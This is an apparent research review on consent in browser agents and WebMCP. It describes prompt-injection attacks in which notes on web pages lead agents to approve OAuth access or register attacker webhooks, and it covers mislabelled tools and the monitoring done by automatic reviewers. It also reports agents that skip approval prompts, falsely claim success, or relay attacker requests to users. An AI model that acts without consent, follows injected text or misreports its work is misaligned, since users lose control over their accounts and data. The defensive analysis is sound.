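Outside researchers began reporting flaws in browser agents soon after the products appeared. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite an August 2025 report by Brave on prompt injection in Comet, which competes with Brave's own browser, and October 2025 reports on further flaws in Comet and Atlas. Such reports show that an attack can work, but they don't show that criminals have used it.

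Some attacks have been reported outside tests, but not in enough detail to estimate how often they occur. Chen and colleagues refer to a growing number of real incidents in which attackers manipulated AI agents into leaking access keys, deleting data or starting unauthorised transactions, but this covers agents in general, not only those in browsers. Some of the attacks Anthropic uses to train Claude come from real-world monitoring, but the company does not say how many, or whether any user suffered a loss. Framing attacks on a tool list may also go unreported, because the customer still receives the product.

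Vendors do not always accept that a reported flaw is a security fault. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 10,121 MCP servers for flaws, including those that appear only when an agent uses several tools together. They checked 150 of the reports by hand and confirmed 124. One confirmed flaw was in how a widely used browser-automation server handled file paths. The report was first judged out of scope, but a later patch fixed the same behaviour.

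When a new attack succeeds against a current model, Anthropic usually adds it to the library used to train future models and safeguards. The sharp fall in attack success rates between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 suggests that this works well against known kinds of attack, though the agent can still read one site and type into another. Google has described a limit on which sites Gemini in Chrome can reach during a task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how the browser decides which sites are relevant, or whether a hostile page could influence that decision.

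## Who is asked for consent, and when?

A consent prompt protects the user of a browser agent only if it appears before the action and shows what will happen, including what data the tool will receive. The user must also make the decision, rather than a model acting in the user's place. WebMCP gives pages control of a set of labels that influence whether a prompt appears, and of a function through which a tool can ask the user for input.

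### Labels that affect whether a prompt appears

Chrome for Developers (2026), in guidance for site owners updated on 1 September, lists three annotations that a page can attach to a tool.

| Label | What the page declares | Intended use | How a dishonest page could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | Helps the agent decide when to ask for confirmation | Attach it to a tool that does change something |
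| Untrusted content | The result includes text from users or outside sources | Tells the agent to treat the result with more care | Leave it off |
| Consequential | The action is high-stakes or hard to undo, such as a money transfer | Lets the agent or browser ask the user first | Leave it off |

In April 2026, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft contained only the read-only label. According to W3C, Johann Hofmann argued at the group's 14 May meeting that a simple division between reading and writing did not fit well with keeping a person in control. People like to undo things while exploring an interface, and agents should be able to do the same. The group considered "reversible", "destructive" and "consequential", but no word suited every case. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it is not, but a calendar invitation sent to other people is harder to classify.

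Hofmann wanted the labels to guide the agent's software, not the model. Victor Huang of Microsoft gave the example of a research agent limited to tools labelled read-only. Such a filter follows a fixed rule, so hostile text can't change which tools it allows. But the filter would also allow any tool whose author had falsely labelled it read-only.

The draft defines a read-only tool as one that does not modify any state, so a consent prompt based on that definition would cover purchases and deletions but not the disclosure of personal information. The dress shop's search tool, for example, would be accurately labelled read-only even though it receives the customer's age. MCP also has a label for tools that deal with outside parties. Huang thought that label made little sense on the web because every tool there deals with outside parties, but Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla gave adding an item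 to a shopping basket as a counterexample.

### The page labels its own tools

The label that determines whether the user is asked for consent comes from the page, which may be what the user needs protection from. Chrome for Developers recommends that agents assume an unlabelled tool changes something. This default is cautious, but a hostile page can turn it off with a read-only label or a sentence in the tool's description. The guidance counts user confirmation among its deterministic guardrails, which do not depend on a model's judgement, but under this rule the page's own words determine whether confirmation happens. The read-only label may also make a model more likely to call the tool, though the June tests by Lee and colleagues gave conflicting results on this.

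WebKit raised the problem in June, when it formally opposed WebMCP. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) attributes WebKit's statement to Mike Wyrzykowski. An excerpt in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* cites the specification's own caveat that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior." WebKit would prefer sites to improve their ordinary HTML, so that people and agents rely on the same controls. The user could then at least see the button the agent was about to press, although a dishonest page can mislabel a button too.

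MCP's developers had the same argument when they added labels to that protocol in 2025. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how an application could use a label it could not trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that applications should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The developers decided to call every label a hint, which applications must distrust unless it comes from a trusted server. Most applications trust a server once it is installed. WebMCP has no installation step, so a browser agent that followed the same rule would have to distrust the labels on almost every site it visited.

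An agent could let a page's untrusted labels add confirmation prompts but never remove them. It can respond to a "consequential" label by asking the user for confirmation without trusting the page, whereas skipping confirmation because of a "read-only" label is safe only if the label is true. Similarly, the documentation for agent-browser, a program that lets agents operate a browser, states that a page's claim that a tool is read-only cannot bypass the confirmation rules of the software running the agent. The drawback is that users see more prompts, because an agent that ignores read-only labels needs some other way to recognise a harmless product search.

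One alternative is to judge a tool by its behaviour. Jones, in a comment to the W3C's Security Interest Group, called for a separate layer that tests a tool's intent against its results. Without it, Jones feared, an agent might order goods on the user's credit card. The browser could do some of this testing, since it can detect when a supposedly read-only tool submits a form or contacts another company's server. But a legitimate product search also sends a request to the shop's server, and the browser can't see what the server does with it. The browser would also have to hold a suspicious request until the user responded, because consent has to come before the data leaves.

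The agent's software could also decide when to ask for consent based on the whole session, since the same tool can be harmless in one session and dangerous in another. The Model Context Protocol blog suggests stricter approval rules once an agent has read something untrusted, to guard against the combination of private data, hostile text and outgoing requests that Trail of Bits also warned about. But this combination is common for browser agents. An agent that reads product reviews while signed in to a shop already has all three, so this rule alone could produce prompts on much of the web.

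### When the tool itself asks

A tool can also pause to ask the user something. The draft provides a function for this, requestUserInteraction, which the page's code can use to show a confirmation dialog, for example. As of April, the Web Machine Learning Community Group had not yet written the steps a browser should follow when a tool calls this function.

Brandon Walderman of Microsoft explained at the May meeting that the page shows the consent question and handles the answer, and can do both without informing the agent. If a customer tells an agent to order shoes, the shop's tool can show the customer a form during the call, and the agent receives only the final result. This protects the customer when the shop is honest and the agent has misunderstood something, but not when the tool is hostile, because its author can leave the question out.

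According to W3C, VanderSloot warned that an abusive site could bombard the user with requests, and wanted a guarantee that the user would always see any question from a tool during a call. That guarantee is hard to give when the user is not looking at the browser. For example, Cloudflare has experimental WebMCP support in a hosted version of Chrome that runs without a visible window, so a page's dialog could open unseen.

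According to W3C, the group discussed a replacement called requestUserInput on 11 June, which would have three modes. In interactive mode, the page collects the answer itself, much as before. In form mode, the agent's software shows the user a form and passes the answers to the tool. In URL mode, the user opens a separate address, for example to enter login details without giving them to the agent. The group agreed to specify interactive mode first and to continue discussing the other two. On 1 September, Chrome for Developers still named the older function.

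### What the prompt can show

When a browser or agent does ask the user, much of the available wording comes from the page. The draft specification lets a tool carry a title for the browser to display in its own interface. An attacker could title a tool that collects personal data "Address check", and the user would read the attacker's words in a window that appears to come from the browser. The group discussed this danger on 11 December 2025. According to W3C's minutes, malicious sites could exploit text they control inside a trusted prompt.

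The customer would learn more from seeing the values the agent is about to send than from seeing the title. They might notice an age in a search for dresses, or a bank balance in an order for shoes. The browser has these values before it runs the tool, so it could display them without trusting the page's description. The customer still wouldn't know what the tool does with the data afterwards.

A truthful prompt can also come too late. Suppose the shoe shop's page includes a fake address-checking tool, labelled read-only, that sends the customer's address to an attacker. The agent calls the tool without asking, then asks for approval to buy the shoes. The prompt shows the right shoes at the right price, so the customer has good reason to approve the purchase, but the attacker already has the address.

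Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* observes that, apart from the camera, microphone, location and notifications, most browser capabilities that require permission are technical and hard to explain. Users can't weigh benefits against risks if they don't understand what a prompt is for. Page-supplied tools add to this difficulty because users may not know that they exist. *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, includes the concern that users might have to ask the agent which tools a page offers. As of March 2026, no MCP application showed a tool's labels in its approval prompts either, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

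### Which party should ask?

The site, the agent and the browser could each ask for consent before a purchase. The customer has to answer the same question several times if they all ask, and is never asked if each expects another to do it. The WebMCP group discussed double prompting in December 2025, and in September 2026 Chrome's guidance still described consent across parties as under discussion.

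At the December meeting, Huang described a browser permission similar to those that sites already request, but adjustable to the number and kind of tools. Huang also pointed out that a page can change its tools while it runs, so there is no fixed set to check. A customer's approval of a shop's tools on Monday might therefore cover different tools on Tuesday. Hofmann suggested that the specification could require agents to obtain consent without dictating what the prompt looks like. Walderman worried that some extensions might skip the consent checks, which a written requirement would not prevent.

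It is also unclear who is responsible when the agent and the site misunderstand each other. In slides discussing the ambiguous "finalizeCart" tool, Huang asks whether the agent should have inferred the right meaning or the site should have tested the name with different agents and in different languages. A clear prompt from either one could prevent the unwanted order, but WebMCP does not yet assign that duty to anyone.

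The Technical Architecture Group has not settled the matter. At a meeting in September, Marcos Cáceres, who had contributed to WebKit's objection, said that the permission layer was still missing and that WebMCP's developers knew it. In August, Dominic Farolino of Google had told the reviewers that a web interface can't solve the wider problem, because it can't stop an agent from reading the user's email and typing personal details into the wrong site. He said agents already run that risk without WebMCP. Matthew Atkinson replied that an addition to the web platform should improve on the present situation.

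Farolino's argument is convincing for information that an agent carries from site to site. It is weaker for the labels and the confirmation function, because WebMCP introduces them and its developers can change their rules. According to W3C TAG, the reviewers shared their concerns on 26 October but reached no resolution. They plan a separate document on agentic browsing, covering security, privacy and the delegation of a user's identity.

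### Permission systems in research

Researchers have proposed many ways to give users control over agents without asking them about everything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. It examines how users state rules, how the software translates them into internal rules, and how it enforces them.

Twelve of the systems try to save the user effort, for instance by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them from the user's request. Eleven express their rules in a precise formal language. Twelve enforce rules with fixed code or the user's answers rather than a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system does all three, but they list one system, FORGE, in every group, so the gap may be a little smaller than they suggest.

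Only three of the systems ask the user to judge actions as they arise. Two of those remember the answers and apply them to later requests, which reduces the number of prompts but could be a problem with WebMCP. If the software stored approvals by tool name, it would apply the customer's approval of a real checkout tool to a fake one with the same name.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Two of the six allow this only between sessions, so a customer who becomes suspicious halfway through a purchase can't withdraw permission at that point.

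### Permission in five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up new accounts and gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and tried to revoke access afterwards. They did not test WebMCP tools.

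| Product | How it handled permission | Limit on the user's control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action covered by a permission | No way to approve in advance or turn off the prompts |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Acted in a remote browser without permission settings | No way to set which actions to allow or refuse |
| Claude | Offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" | No way to ensure a prompt every time under "Needs approval" |
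| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to files and folders | No way found to revoke that access inside the app |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional automatic reviewer | No way to use the reviewer for some tools only |

ChatGPT's agent mode was the only browser agent among the five. It opened Gmail in the remote browser without asking, although chat mode required permission for the same kind of access. Michael and Roesner concluded that users had no opportunity to approve or deny the agent's actions. Their tests covered only a few tasks, so the agent might still have stopped before a more serious action, such as a purchase.

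The Claude chatbot sometimes did not ask for approval even when the user had chosen "Needs approval". In one test, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the tool call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The draft did little harm, since the researchers had asked for it and Claude had not sent it. But the setting's name did not suggest any exceptions, and the only stricter option was to block the tool.

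Michael and Roesner believe that a model decided to skip the prompt. The log shows that the software skipped it, but not why. A fixed rule exempting drafts could have produced the same entry, and a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. In either case, the software did not let the user decide, although the user had asked to.

The prompts OpenAI describes for its site tools, launched in August, belong to the browser built into the desktop app, so they do not show whether agent mode's remote browser has gained permission settings. Michael and Roesner reproduced Claude's behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Their paper cites news articles from as late as September but mentions no reply or fix. These findings are therefore best read as describing the products in mid-2026.

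### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a model that decides for the user whether an action may go ahead. In Codex, the reviewer was off unless users explicitly chose to turn it on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an optional "auto mode" in which a model decides on every action. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often offered little middle ground between frequent prompts and a reviewer whose decisions users could barely see or control. Frequent prompts can wear users down until they approve too much.

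A reviewer's effect on consent depends on whether it can approve actions or only refuse them. ChatGPT's chat mode appeared to use a reviewer that could only refuse. When the researchers asked it to send an email that resembled a prompt injection, it refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks. The refusal overrode the user's wishes, but it did not allow any action without the user's approval. A reviewer that can approve actions removes the consent prompt, so the user's protection depends on the model's judgement.

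For WebMCP, Chrome for Developers suggests a similar reviewer, which it calls a critic. The critic compares the planned call with the user's request, usually without seeing the untrusted text that may have misled the agent. It can also check whether the call includes personal data that the tool doesn't need, so it might stop the dress shop from receiving the customer's age. But like Anthropic's action classifier, it would struggle to catch a false checkout tool, because the tool's name and inputs can match those of a real purchase.

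## Can an agent give the consent meant for its user?

A browser agent can press "Approve" on a screen meant for its user, and the service usually records the approval as the user's own. In tests by Hossen, published in October 2026, a short note on a web page made agents approve in every undefended run of the main experiment. The attacker didn't need to alter any tools. A check at the service stopped the approvals, but it relies on information that most services do not have.

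Many services let other companies' software into a user's account through OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. The user sees a screen naming the company and the access it wants, then approves or refuses. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, points out that OAuth assumes a person gives consent at that moment. Criminals already trick people into approving such requests, a practice called consent phishing. In September, the FBI warned that one click could give hackers access to a whole account (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens could give hackers*). When an agent is acting in the user's session, attackers can try to persuade the agent instead.

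### The confused deputy

Hossen calls the agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that holds one party's authority and lets another party choose how to use it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

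The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy rejected having the compiler check file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was a capability, a single item that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

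A browser agent acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session, and the page's content determines what the agent approves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text it has read. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, but an agent may refuse a request on one page and accept it on another, so testing can easily miss the fault.

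Two other web attacks closely resemble this problem, but the usual defences against them fail here. In cross-site request forgery, one site exploits the user's login on another. Services defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form, but an agent opens and submits the real form, so its request passes this check. In clickjacking, an attacker embeds a real page in a disguised frame so that the user presses a button without realising what it does. Services can forbid other sites from embedding their pages, but this has no effect on an agent that opens the page directly.

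### Approving access and registering an address

Hossen tested agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in June 2026. The agents used Browser Use, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a browser, and received pages as text, without screenshots. The attacker could write on one page that the agent read during its task, much like someone who can comment on a shared document or a support ticket.

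In the first situation, the user asked for a summary of a page about setting up a billing export. The attacker's note described an unfinished access request as blocking the export and linked to the approval screen on another origin. On that screen, an outside company's program called Billing Export Helper requested access to the user's billing workspace. The user had not asked the agent to approve anything.

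In the second case, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The attacker's note listed a webhook to register. A webhook is an address where a service sends a message whenever something happens in an account, such as when an invoice is created. Whoever controls the address would keep receiving the account's billing events after the agent had finished.

The first situation is the clearer failure. In the second, the user had delegated the setup work, and a guide is a natural place to look for the address. Hossen still counts the registration as unauthorised because the user never chose where the billing data should go. This rule is reasonable for security, but a person following the same guide might have made the same mistake.

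### Results without a defence

The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs, approving access in 53 and registering a webhook in 20. In every approval run, the screen displayed an identifier containing the word "privileged", and in ten of those runs it also displayed a request to review the details before approving.

No agent sent a request in the 92 runs with a harmless note, but these runs are a weaker comparison than that result suggests. In 72 of them, Hossen used a version of the first situation in which the note said that no access changes were needed and nothing linked to the approval screen, so the agents had little opportunity to send a request. The other 20 are better evidence because the guide still linked to the settings page where an agent could have registered a webhook.

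The perfect success rate applies to a direct note in the page's main text. Hossen also tested other models and a second, less direct note in small print, using pages that labelled the parties' roles.

| Model | Direct note | Less direct note in small print |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

GPT-5.4 did better here than the newer GPT-5.5 did in the main experiment, but the two models were tested on different pages, so the results don't show that OpenAI's models have become easier to mislead. Hossen did not test any of the leading models from the second half of 2026.

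Whether an agent pauses for the user's consent also depends on its framework. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), a study of how agents respond to advertisements, reports that Browser Use can run a long task without pausing, whereas OpenAI's Operator stopped for the user's confirmation at logins, purchases and subscriptions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a similar difference: ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Perplexity's Comet proceeds on its own once started. An agent that recognised the approval screen as sensitive and stopped there would have given the user a chance to refuse.

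### Approvals with no attacker

Agents also grant unnecessary access even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on Android phone tasks and inserted a permission request partway through each one. For example, while the agent was setting an alarm, the clock app requested microphone access so the user could stop alarms by voice. The agent should have refused or asked the user, since an alarm works without a microphone.

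The study then tried two additions to the agents' instructions. One was a brief reminder to ask whether the task required the permission, and the other was a four-step procedure that ended in refusal if the task did not require it. Each cell gives the share of unneeded permissions the agents granted, then the share of needed ones.

| Model | No addition | Brief reminder | Four-step procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
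| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% / 100% | 23% / 94% | 0% / 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 56% / 96% | 18% / 93% | 2% / 53% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 27% / 74% | 16% / 68% | 1% / 28% |
| GPT-5 | 26% / 68% | 3% / 35% | 0% / 16% |

The four-step procedure stopped nearly all unneeded grants, but it also made the agents refuse most of the permissions their tasks needed, such as notifications for an alarm. The brief reminder worked better for Gemini and Qwen, but it halved the rate at which GPT-5 granted needed permissions.

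The name of the app making the request had a large effect, and attackers can choose the names of their own programs. During a calendar task, the agents granted an identical request in 26 of 32 runs when it appeared to come from the calendar app, but never when it appeared to come from a music app. This may help explain Hossen's results, because a program called Billing Export Helper sounds like part of a billing export.

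### A written policy and labelled pages

Hossen also tested whether a written policy would stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from approving access. The instructions told the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval, and not to trust text on web pages. It still approved the request in 7 of 10 attack runs, compared with 10 of 10 without the policy. Ten runs are too few to show that the policy helped, since chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). The agent also failed to complete one of ten approvals the user had requested.

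The same policy let through only 1 attack in 10 on another version of the pages. In that version, the web addresses included each party's role, the page's code marked the attacker's note as untrusted, and the approval screen used terms such as "OAuth consent". The first version did not label the parties, and its approval screen described the request as an access review. The difference between 7 and 1 attacks in 10 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), and the most likely explanation is that the model recognised words from the policy on the labelled pages.

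Attackers have no reason to mark a note as untrusted, so a developer who tested the policy only on labelled pages, where it stopped nine attacks in ten, could overestimate how well it works. The labelled pages were still somewhat realistic, because genuine approval screens often use OAuth's vocabulary. Hossen also changed several features at once, so nobody can tell which cue made the difference. The policy's success rate on real websites could fall between the two results.

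Hossen recommends testing defences on pages without such labels, and including tasks that differ from the page in one detail.

### When the task and the page name different accounts

In one such test, the user authorised Billing Export Helper to access an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the screen requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all 5 runs. GPT-5.5 did not submit it in any of 8 runs, and its replies explained that the accounts did not match.

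Yet GPT-5.5 had approved access in all 8 of its undefended attack runs, where the user had not mentioned any account. It seems to have checked the screen against the task when the task included relevant details, but not to have treated missing authorisation as a reason to stop. A precise request may therefore offer some protection with certain models, though these results come from a single set of pages.

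### A check at the service

Hossen's remedy leaves the agent as it is and has the service check each request. It works in five steps.

1. Before the agent opens any page, software records what the user's task authorises. For an access approval, this is the company's program and the account, and for a webhook, it is the address. If the task names nothing, the record is empty.
2. The service receives this record, which Hossen calls the authority envelope, through a channel that web pages cannot write to.
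3. The agent carries out the task. If a page misleads it, it sends the unauthorised request just as it would without the check.
4. The service compares the request with the record. For an access approval, it uses its own information about which program asked for access to which account.
5. If the two match, the service completes the action. Otherwise, it returns an error page.

The agents sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs with this check, and the service rejected it every time. Agents often tried again after a rejection, sending 103 requests in total, so a check that applied only to the first attempt would have failed. The service completed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

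These figures show only that the comparison works when the record is correct. The record was empty in all 70 attack runs, so the service was bound to reject everything. The five runs in which Claude submitted the wrong account were a harder test, because a service that checked only the program's name would have accepted them. In 40 of the 73 authorised runs, Hossen supplied the record directly. In the other 33, a program extracted it from the task, but Hossen had written that program to recognise the two forms of request used in the experiment. Software that interprets ordinary requests would sometimes block actions the user wanted or allow ones the user did not.

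Hagverdiyev's *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) independently supports checking at the service. Hagverdiyev recorded a model's request once, then submitted the same request under broad permissions and under permissions limited to the task, so any difference in outcome came from the permissions and not from the model choosing differently. Five small models made decisions after reading hostile text. With broad permissions, between 8.9 and 37.8 per cent of those decisions led to harmful actions. With limited permissions, none did, and the service refused no permitted request. As in Hossen's study, the researcher had specified the correct permissions in advance.

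Common software for building agents does not make this comparison unless developers add it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All control which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against what the user authorised. An agent with permission to make payments could therefore pay the wrong person.

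### What the check costs

The service has to distinguish the agent's requests from the user's, although both arrive in the same session. It also needs a trustworthy way to receive the record of what the user authorised. A company that runs agents on its own applications can arrange both, but an independent service would need a common standard for identifying agents and passing on their permissions. Webhooks are easier to protect because the request contains the full address, which the user's browser could itself compare with what the user authorised.

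Users also have to be more specific. A request to complete any pending setup tasks contains no address, so the service would reject every webhook in the guide, including legitimate ones. The user would then have to repeat the request with the address written out, and looking up each address would remove part of the reason for using an agent. Hossen did not measure how often users would have to do this.

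A working version would also have to cover how much access is granted. In the experiment, the service checked that the requested access matched its own record, but not that the user had agreed to that much. An attacker whose program the user had authorised could therefore have asked for more access than the user intended to give.

The check also protects only the routes that include it. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a code repository that can be shared through a guarded dialog or through a typed command that bypasses the guard. A false WebMCP tool could avoid the check altogether by sending data straight to the attacker, since the legitimate service would never receive a request to reject.

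Another option is to put the approval where the agent can't reach it. *AI Identity* describes a procedure where the service sends the consent request to a device the user registered earlier, such as a phone, and grants access only after the user approves it there. This would stop an agent in the browser from approving the request on its own, but the outcome would depend on whether the user read the request properly.

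### Summaries that pass on the attacker's request

Blocking the agent doesn't necessarily stop the attack, because the agent can still pass the request to the user in its report. The service rejected the access approval in 53 runs, and in 49 of them the agent listed approving the request as a next step in its closing summary. In two others, the agent falsely reported that it had approved the access. It never warned in a summary that the request was unrelated to the user's task.

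This happens because the note is still in the text the model uses to write its summary. The agent had accepted the approval as part of the work, and the error page showed only that it could not complete the review, so a summary of unfinished work would naturally include the approval. The error page for webhooks was clearer, and every summary in those runs correctly reported that the registration had failed.

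A user who follows the summary's advice may open the approval screen and press the button themselves. This is consent phishing, delivered by the user's own assistant. The remedy's requirement that tasks be specific could even help the attacker. If the user copies the program's name from the summary into a new request, the record will include that program and the service will let the agent approve it.

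Agents often misreport ordinary failures too. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed simulated customer-service conversations and found that agents claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 per cent of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Having a second model review the conversations helped little, because the reviewing models tended to take confident language as evidence that the agent had finished. *AgentTell* (2026) found that browser agents revealed private information through the links they chose and often told users that they had protected it.

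A fixed report format can reduce false claims of success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that models claimed success in 22.8 per cent of replies after a tool had visibly failed. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3 per cent, and a form with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8 per cent. But these tests did not involve an attacker. In Hossen's runs, the attacker's request would have fitted into the field for the next action, and the form would have made it look more official.

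Hossen instead recommends that the user receive the service's decision directly, and that software treat the agent's summary as if it contained text from the web page. For the billing export, the user would see whatever the agent wrote, but also that the service had refused Billing Export Helper because the task had not authorised it.

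## Do people stop harmful actions when they are asked?

People often approve harmful actions when an agent asks for permission, but how often they do so depends heavily on the design of the prompt. In three studies published between August and November 2026, participants approved between 24 and 86 per cent of the requests they should have refused. The lowest rate came from a screen that explained the consequences of each action, and the highest from ordinary prompts to run a command. None of these studies used tools supplied by a web page, so they are evidence about consent prompts in general.

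*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on how people respond to permission requests and warnings. Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles boilerplate they have seen before. But Akhawe and Felt's 2013 research on browser warnings showed that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so people do not ignore every warning.

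### Approval rates for ordinary prompts

Claude Code has traditionally asked users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports 97 per cent.

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if one in a hundred were harmful. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, so this figure does not show how they would respond to a dangerous command.

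Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers refused it (13.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 16 per cent).

The test setting is a bigger reason to doubt the results than the sample size. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command could do them little harm. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual or more eager to finish.

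Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many. But the post does not say whether Anthropic randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it did not, the refusal rate may have been lower after 50 prompts because the testers who got that far were the ones who clicked fastest.

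Anthropic published these results to explain why an automatic reviewer would replace most prompts in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the commands that the testers saw. It replaced most prompts on 14 August for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend the change to most of its apps on those plans.

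The automatic reviewer did somewhat less well on harder cases. In an earlier test, it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic found that in the cases it let through, the reviewer usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The company advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with it.

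### Prompts, automatic review and rules written in advance

Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed results from 113 people with no professional background in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions served the tasks Yan had set, and the other seven went beyond them, for instance by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

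One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Prompt for every action | Automatic review | Rules written in advance |
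|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions stopped overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. After adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points fewer than the group that saw every prompt (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points fewer than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

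The rules failed mainly because participants left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The approval rate may be high partly because participants who had chosen "never" for a category did not see prompts for it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But this can't explain the whole result, because the group also stopped fewer actions overall, even counting those that the "never" rules blocked.

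Automatic review did not help much in this experiment because the model could only allow an action or ask the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who still had to decide on each one. Anthropic's reviewer can block an action itself, which may explain why it did much better than people in the company's test.

Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Yan counted this call as unrequested, but few travellers would mind it. Excluding it lowers the approval rates to 32 per cent with a prompt for every action, 40 per cent with automatic review and 61 per cent with rules. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked the participants what they wanted from an assistant. The participants who wrote rules later saw prompts for 56 unrequested actions that they had said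 it should never take, and approved 24.

The participants had no real money or messages at stake, and 18 actions were probably too few to cause much fatigue. Yan also added people to the rules group after the first round of recruitment, though the original sample of 94 gave a similar result. A more important limitation for page-supplied tools is that Yan's prompts truthfully described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. A malicious page can give its own tool a misleading title, so people would probably make worse decisions about those tools.

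### Why people stop reading

Many people who use agents at work say they do not read every permission request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

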